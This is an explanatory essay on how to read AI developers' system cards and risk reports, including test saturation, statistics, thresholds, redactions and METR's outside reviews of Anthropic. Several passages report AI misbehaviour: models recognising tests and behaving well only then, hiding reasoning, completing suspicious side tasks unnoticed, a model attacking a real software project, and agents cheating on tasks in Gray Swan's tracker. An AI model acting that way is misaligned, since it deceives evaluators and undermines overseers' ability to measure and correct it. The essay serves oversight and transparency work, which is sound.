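Changes in wording can be early warnings. In September, Anthropic wrote that the threat from automated research was "not applicable" to Mythos 5.1, which is firmer than the "uncertain" judgement it gave for Mythos 5.2 a day before announcing that the company had met the threshold. It is also useful to compare the weaknesses that Anthropic gives as reasons for a judgement. For Mythos 5.1, it added misrepresenting the conclusions of published research and giving laboratory estimates with too much confidence. The model now almost never invents citations. If Anthropic drops a listed weakness from a later card, readers will know that one reason for the judgement is gone, even if the conclusion stays the same.

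New sections in a system card can show what a developer has learned from an incident, such as the UK test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Going by the section numbers in Mowshowitz's account, the Mythos 5.2 card has a section on models' tendency to publish harmful content to public software registries and another on the UK testing. Neither is in the contents list of the Mythos 5.1 card.

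### Tests that stop separating models

A test becomes less useful for comparing models when most of them score near the top. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. But models in the Mythos Preview card had already scored between 0.79 and 1.00, so a new model has little room to show improvement.

A test can also stop distinguishing between models while their scores are still well below perfect. On the old version of the virology questions, Opus 4.6 scored 0.483 and Mythos Preview 0.574. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 then scored 0.56 and 0.59. The scores hardly changed after April, although Anthropic's models kept improving in other areas.

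Developers can sometimes get useful information from an old test by scoring it differently. Anthropic used to report the score of a model's best RNA design and the accuracy of its predictions for all sequences. It now also reports the score of a typical design and the accuracy for the top 5% of sequences, which distinguish recent models better. However, the change makes it harder to compare recent models with those tested before it.

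### Changed conditions and models that recognise tests

Some of the biology scores for Mythos 5.1 come from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot, and others from the finished model. Anthropic found that even the helpful-only version refused or did worse on a small share of dangerous tasks. These scores may therefore understate what a persistent user could get from the model.

The budget also affects how the model compares with people. In the RNA test, people had two to three hours, and the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The forum post *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. It prices a million tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and those prices alone would make the ratio 6 to 15, before counting the model's graphics processor. The model might have scored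 higher with a larger budget, and its low cost is part of the risk.

A model that recognises tests can also distort the results. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10% of realistic situations and never recognises tests. A new model has the same tendency, but it recognises 60% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The developer would measure a fall from 10% to 4%, although the new model misbehaves as often as the old one outside the tests.

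Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5.1 had deliberately underperformed, but the model was among the best it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing side tasks unnoticed. A lower rate of bad behaviour in a new model is more convincing if the developer also shows that the model recognises tests no more often than its predecessor.

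### Thresholds that change between cards

Two models can both be "below the threshold" even though the threshold changed between their assessments. Anthropic revised its automated research threshold in version 3.1 of its policy, five days before it published the Mythos Preview card. It revised the novel weapons threshold in version 3.3, two days before the card for Opus 4.8. It changed the automated research threshold again in version 3.4, between the cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

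The April change clarified a threshold that a company could have crossed on one reading but not on another. Version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and specified that it meant the rate of progress.

Anthropic said on its policy page that the change did not significantly alter the substance, but it listed "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog. After such a revision, a developer could judge each new model against both the old and new thresholds for at least one system card.

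Even when system cards use the same tests and thresholds, a comparison can't include results that developers never publish. Anthropic based part of its judgement about Mythos 5.1 on internal measures of research speed, many of which it had redacted from the August Risk Report. It later redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment. If a card doesn't mention a test result, a reader cannot tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and left out an unfavourable result.

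### When a difference could be chance

Suppose an old model answers 30 of 50 questions correctly and a new one answers 36. Their scores are 60% and 72%, a difference of 12 percentage points. If the two models answered separate random samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.094, or 9.4 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about −6 to +30 points, so the new model could be much better or slightly worse. If the two percentages stayed the same, each model would need to answer about 118 questions for the interval to exclude zero.

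Developers usually give both models the same questions, so the uncertainty in the score difference depends on which questions each model solved. If the new model solved all 30 of the old one's questions and six more, the interval would be about +3 to +21 points, so the improvement is probably real. If it solved 16 new questions but failed 10 that the old model had solved, the interval would be about −8 to +32, which includes zero. The headline scores are the same in both cases. Developers could remove this ambiguity by publishing how many answers changed in each direction, which would not reveal the dangerous questions.

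Some real samples are much smaller than 50. Three chemistry experts rated how much help Mythos 5.1 gave them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3), and the third gave it a 0. The average is 2 and the median is 3, but replacing the third expert could raise the average by a point or more.

Larger measurements are uncertain too. On its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00, so a gain of one or two points between cards would be weak evidence that capabilities had improved.

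### From a test score to a catastrophe

Even a real increase in a test score does not raise the chance of catastrophe by the same proportion, because an attack can fail at stages the test does not cover. In the invented example below, an attacker has to complete three stages, and two new models each improve on the current one at a single stage.

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Average score | Chance of completing all three |
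|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 90% | 50% | 2% | 47% | 0.9% |
| New model A | 90% | 75% | 2% | 56% | 1.35% |
| New model B | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |

Model A has the higher average score, but model B is more than three times as dangerous because it helps with the stage where attackers nearly always fail. Even these figures don't account for how many people would attempt an attack or whether each model's filters would stop them.

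Anthropic treats its RNA and virus-shell tests as necessary but insufficient signs of dangerous ability. It also warns that short tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive. The test results can therefore overstate or understate the risk.

It is difficult to know which score should cause alarm. Anthropic sets levels of notable performance for its automated biology tests, and Mythos 5.1 passed at least one level in every test except DNA screening. This did not put the model over the threshold for novel weapons, a judgment that depended mainly on the tests with people. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2 but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

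Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports from that model's teams without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The increase in days suggests rapid progress despite what the feasibility scores suggest is a remaining barrier. The card's readers need to know how Anthropic would weigh the two measures if both rose.

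### Cards from different companies

When system cards come from two companies, their results can also differ because the companies test differently. Suppose each company's model can answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions. One company tests a version that never refuses and reports 60%. The other tests its finished product, which refuses a third of the questions, and reports 40%. The second product may be safer to release, but the scores do not show that the underlying model is less capable.

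Companies also measure danger against different baselines. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices with the help from tools available in 2021. A footnote in Anthropic's policy gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel weapons. Because these are different threats, the same model could be "High" under OpenAI's framework and "below the threshold" under Anthropic's policy.

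A table that lists rival models side by side may still combine results obtained under different conditions. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic took most figures for other developers' models from those developers' published results or from public leaderboards, and ran some of the tests itself. Comparisons deserve more weight when one organisation tested every model under the same conditions.

### Audits of system cards and the STREAM standard

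Outside audits have mostly found that developers report too little for readers to check their conclusions. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman examined reports on dangerous capabilities from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He found that the companies usually did not explain why they took their results to mean that their models were safe, particularly for biology and cyberattacks, even though the models often seemed to do well on the tests. They also disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how much the tests had underestimated the models' capabilities.

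A larger study from November 2025, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, covered social effects rather than catastrophic risk. Anka Reuel and colleagues analysed 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 sources of later evaluations. They found that the developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that it had declined over time in areas such as bias and environmental impact. This is only indirect evidence about how developers report weapons tests, but it shows that cards do not automatically become more complete as the industry matures.

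The 2026 review of the Mythos 5.1 card examined one judgement in detail, that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, but thought the judgement might depend on fewer than ten experts and doubted that such slow, subjective tests could keep up with faster releases. They also objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the model's biology skills.

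A reporting standard could prevent some of these problems. In August 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, short for *A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports*, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It starts with chemical and biological tests. Developers would explain how each test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how they tried to get the model's best performance, how the results compare with a baseline, and how they interpreted the results.

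By these criteria, Anthropic reported the virology questions for Mythos 5.1 fairly well. It named the threat, gave an expert baseline, showed 95% intervals and disclosed the version change. It did less well on interpretation, because it did not say which combination of results would put a model over the threshold for novel weapons.

If two developers followed STREAM fully, their system cards would be easier to compare, but their tests could still use different questions, budgets and human baselines.

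### Measurements made outside the companies

An outside organisation can avoid many of these problems by giving every company's models the same tests. METR does this to measure a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes with 50% probability. A task's length is the time it takes a person to complete it.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update on public models' ability to do AI research. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement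 than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks address a gap in the older tests, which covered work that a computer could check. But if every model scores zero, the results do not show which is closest to succeeding, just as perfect scores do not distinguish between models.

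In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A comparison of two models needs to consider where their time horizons are on the scale as well as the ratio between them.

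METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may publish a measurement some time after a model's release, or not measure the model at all. So a developer's system card may be the only evidence available when people start using a model.

The security startup Gray Swan measures behaviour instead of ability. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in early December 2026, shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios:

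| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates for Google's two models differ almost eightfold, so knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to how its next one will behave. Very different patterns can also produce the same average. If every scenario counted equally, a model would have a rate of 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2, whether it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others or cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. In the first case, the developer would have one specific fault to fix, while in the second, the model would have a general tendency to cheat that could appear anywhere.

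## What redactions hide and what outside reviewers can check

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. In the private version, the company thought it plausible that the speed had more than doubled. Outsiders could not have found this difference by comparing public documents. They learned of the private wording in November, after METR had reviewed that version.

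### What Anthropic can remove, and from whom

Anthropic's policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redacting a Risk Report, but the list is open-ended. The company aims to keep redactions to a minimum, and since July 2026 the policy has required it to disclose each one. Anthropic also tries to give a brief reason for each redaction, but warns that this will often be very general.

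A marked redaction shows readers that something is missing, but not how much it matters. Suppose a public report contains the sentence "The model failed most of our sabotage tests", followed by a redaction. The missing words could be the names of the tests, or they could be "but it passed the two hardest". Anthropic could give public safety as the reason for either redaction.

Employees provide one check, because some of them can read both the redacted and complete versions. In 2025, technical staff in general could see the text that Anthropic had removed from its pilot sabotage report. In July 2026 the company narrowed this kind of access. It must now give the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than everyone with regular clearance, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is both important to the risk assessment and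 too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The limit is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it can keep some of the most important evidence from most staff. The policy doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses who gets the complete report.

An outside reviewer can see more than most employees do. In a formal review, Anthropic can withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, such as its right to treat information as confidential. It can't withhold a passage just because it is sensitive or might leak.

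### When an outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must get a full outside review only when a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

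The condition about the threshold is circular. Outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic has already concluded that a model has crossed the threshold, but that is one of the main judgements a reviewer would check. If the company wrongly concludes that its models are just below the threshold, it can redact the evidence for that conclusion without having to show it to anyone outside.

Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, regardless of the models' capabilities. It had not requested one for the August report, according to thezvi, who thought it should at least do so next time. The Trust can also ask for a private review, which would inform the company's overseers but not the public.

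Reviewers must have experience testing AI for dangerous abilities and no financial interest in Anthropic. They also need reasons to be candid, so a firm that depends entirely on AI companies for its income would not qualify. The Trust approves the reviewers. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it.

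The reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning, explain any disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also assess the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them, whether they balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any are material to the reviewers' disagreements with the report. Reviewers can't reveal confidential information, but they are otherwise free to criticise the report and how Anthropic handled the review.

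Anthropic calls all of this an experiment, and METR has been its main participant.

### The 2025 pilot report

METR had wide access when it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4. It read the full text and a draft of the company's internal review, and looked at sample data from the alignment tests. It also interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming facts the assessment depended on. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

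METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. They disagreed mainly about reasoning that a model does not write down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought that a model might not need to write down simple reasoning about misaligned goals.

The review process improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. However, readers of the final documents could not tell which weaknesses the report's first draft had contained.

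METR found the redactions reasonable, and only a few affected its assessment. Those concerned how much more computing Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's request, Anthropic added a description of what it had removed. The differences between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 matter for judging whether an old assessment covers a new model. METR agreed that the report covered Opus 4.1, but it based this partly on the redacted details, so the public had to rely on METR's judgment.

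### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

For its next review, METR changed its method so that readers could see more of the process. It reviewed two versions of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from February 11, 2026 and one from March 3, and published both reviews. METR recommended the review of the earlier version because that was the version Anthropic had originally sent. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the March 3 version.

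METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk as very low but not negligible. Its two major objections were that Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether Opus 4.6 behaved well because it recognised the tests, and that the company had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities, mainly a small survey of employees. METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment tests.

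The full text contained five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR checked each one:

- Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property. METR thought one of these contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive.
- Anthropic removed the fifth for public safety. METR would have added operational security as a reason.
- METR thought that publishing any of the five would cost Anthropic something without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage cheaply.

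The redactions mattered less than information Anthropic had not included in the report. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed its opinion. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that might reward power-seeking. It told METR privately that the scan had failed for 4% of them, and that staff had checked those by hand and found that they looked no worse than the rest. These and other details persuaded METR to downgrade a significant issue to a minor one.

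Another answer concerned a test of whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious task during normal work. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better at this than earlier models, but then told METR that the test had flaws and that the model was probably worse than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more worried that other tests in the report contained undetected errors.

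A duty to mark redactions does not cover facts like these, because nobody removed them from a document. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each of them. Readers know about them only because METR was able to mention them and chose to.

### The February report on automated research

METR's May review of the February Risk Report was more critical. Much of the evidence METR found inadequate came from another staff survey, this one about how employees used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

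One missing answer can noticeably change the result of a small survey, and a reader who saw only Anthropic's summary could not have found the mistake.

METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it probably would have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because, since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in an important field. METR had made a similar argument in March, when it wrote that several weeks of public use without major incidents had made it more confident.

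When only a company's staff can use a model, outside reviewers can't look for reassurance in what millions of customers have or haven't managed to do with it. A reviewer of the risk from Model 2, for instance, would depend much more on the company's own evidence, including the redacted parts.

METR again wrote both an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. It promised a further review if the revision contained anything else that materially changed its opinion.

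### The October review and the veto

METR had much less material when it reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. These changes did not affect their conclusions.

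Even an unused veto makes the published reviews less informative. If Anthropic had blocked a highly critical review, the public might never have known it existed. A reader who sees several mostly favourable reviews cannot be sure they are typical.

The review appeared on October 20, but METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced new terms on October 15. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that, under those terms, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to its own staff's, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

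Anthropic's control over METR's published words varied widely during the autumn. In September, METR summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit the summary before including it in the system card (METR, 2026).

| METR's text | Anthropic's power over it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for the Mythos 5.1 system card, September | Could review and edit it | METR approved the final wording |
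| Review of the misalignment section, October | Could veto it or redact any part | No redactions and no changes to the conclusions |
| Review of the automated research section, November | Could redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

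All four count as outside assessment, but some are more independent than others. A developer that quotes an evaluator in a system card should also state who had final control over the text.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR reviewed the automated research section of the August report alongside its own study of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. It read the private version and had extensive other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the automated research threshold, which METR called the company's "early warning threshold".

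The disagreement was over a very small numerical difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

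The public sentence fairly described the central estimate, and Anthropic had a reason to lean towards the lower side. But the sentence presented an uncertain judgement as settled. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

An invented margin of error shows how uncertain the judgement could be. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 2.6, and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about 46%. If Anthropic thought the estimate was too high and lowered it to 1.8, with the same proportional margin, the chance would still be about 23%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would be a poor summary of either result because it leaves out the substantial chance that the true figure exceeds 2.

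The wording matters because doubling the rate of progress is the central condition of Anthropic's acceleration test. A company with a speedup of 1.3 is far from the threshold, while one at 1.97 could cross it with its next model or could have crossed it already without knowing. Public readers couldn't tell which described Anthropic. When the company announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold, the news would have been much less surprising to someone who had read the private version in August.

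The wording also affected how much outside checking the policy required. If Anthropic had concluded in August that its models had crossed the threshold, they would have counted as highly capable, and the policy would have required a full outside review of a significantly redacted report. Because Anthropic concluded otherwise, METR's review was voluntary. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the wording for this reason, and it gave METR the private version anyway. But a more self-interested company could use the same discretion to avoid a review.

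METR agreed with the low risk rating, so the difference in wording does not show that the rating was wrong. An early warning threshold is useful only if a company can cross it while the danger is still low. It is therefore important to report when a model nearly crosses the threshold, because the risk rating may not change until much later.

### Why Anthropic redacts, and what METR objects to

Anthropic redacted even more of METR's assessment of its research speed, describing these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, posted on X that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. He accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but Brinsa reports that he defended them because the missing details had commercial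 value and might help rival labs speed up.

This argument for redaction is partly about safety. If a report revealed that a way of using AI had made one stage of training much faster, rivals could copy it within weeks, and the report would speed up the race whose risks it was supposed to measure. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell how much of the motive is safety. Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to separate the two, because protecting intellectual property is a sufficient reason to redact.

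The argument is also much stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A description of a training method could clearly help a competitor, but the sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of 2 describes no method. A rival could learn from it that Anthropic was moving quickly and might then invest more, though the public version had already revealed that AI was making research significantly faster.

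Anthropic lets a few outside evaluators see evidence that it doesn't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants them to understand its systems about as well as it does.

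METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This reliance is more of a problem because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. One honest reviewer could confirm a single clear measurement, but when experts can reasonably disagree about what the evidence means, readers need to know how other experts would interpret it, which the redactions prevent.

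METR's position also has limits. Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its next assessment, which could discourage harsh criticism, although it was willing to reject Anthropic's evidence in its May review.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly against relying on private review. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Auditors usually check a company's claims against an agreed standard, but Cotra points out that AI has no such standard for the risk of losing control. Companies do not make structured claims that someone could clearly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Private opinions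 would not help the field develop those methods, because other researchers could not see what the opinions were based on.

This is a good reason to publish more evidence, but it doesn't justify stopping private reviews in the meantime. Cotra considers outside verification valuable too. Without METR's access, the public would still know only that the speed-up was "not yet" 2.

### Ranges

Anthropic could have told readers much more about the speed-up without explaining its measurement method. The table shows four ways to report the same estimate, using the invented margin of error from above.

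| Public wording | What readers learn about the threshold | What competitors learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Less than 2" | The company thinks it is below | Very little |
| "About 2" | The company is close and may be on either side | Slightly more |
| "Between 1.5 and 2.6, with a 20% to 50% chance of being above 2" | How likely it is that the company has crossed | The rough size of the speed-up |
| "1.97 on this indicator, calculated as follows" | Everything they need to check the estimate | The indicator and possibly the methods behind it |

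The third option seems the best compromise because it would let readers judge how close the company was without revealing which parts of the research had become faster.

A range can also mislead. If a developer's estimate rose from 1.1 in one report to 1.97 in the next, it could publish "1 to 2" both times, and the public would see no change. The developer could also choose a range that ends exactly at the threshold. Stating the chance that the threshold has been crossed avoids both problems, as long as the developer does so in every report.

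### Statements about whether redactions matter

A reviewer who can't reveal redacted evidence can still say whether it affected the conclusions. METR did this for four companies in its Frontier Risk Report, stating that, except where noted, no redacted information from any of them was important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore treat the public evidence as nearly complete.

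Such a statement is less useful when the redactions do matter. For its November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers what kind of evidence is missing. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

It would help if reviewers also said whether the redacted evidence makes the risk look higher or lower than the public evidence does. A statement that it looks higher would reveal no trade secret, and it would have warned readers about the August report. The statement should cover everything the reviewer saw, including private answers to questions, because the failed scan and the flawed stealth test in the Opus 4.6 review were not in the redacted text.

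A second reviewer would make these statements more convincing. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. But its policy allows it to divide a Risk Report among several reviewers, so each section might still have only one. Agreement between two organisations would mean little unless they examined the same evidence separately. The auditors promised under the White House Accord could provide another opinion if they get similar access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

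### Delayed publication

Commercial secrets lose value with time, because a training method that gives a company a lead may be widely known or replaced a year later. Anthropic could therefore publish most redacted passages after a fixed delay, except for information that would still help someone build a weapon or steal a model. Its policy sets no date for restoring redacted text.

Publishing the redacted text after a delay would let outsiders check the reviewers and the company, though too late to influence decisions about the models in the report. If the restored text repeatedly matched the public summary, readers would have good reason to trust the next summary. A company that expected its private wording to become public within a year would also have more reason to keep it consistent with the public summary.

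METR published its review of the August report on November 5, 83 days after the report came out, and revealed the private wording about the factor of 2. Anthropic could have redacted that wording but didn't, which suggests that by then the company saw little harm in releasing it. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 between the report and the review.

Developers can publish some facts without delay because they contain nothing a competitor could copy. One is the date on which a model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Brinsa considers this date one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. If Anthropic listed these dates in each Risk Report, readers could work out how long the company used its strongest models before anyone outside assessed them.
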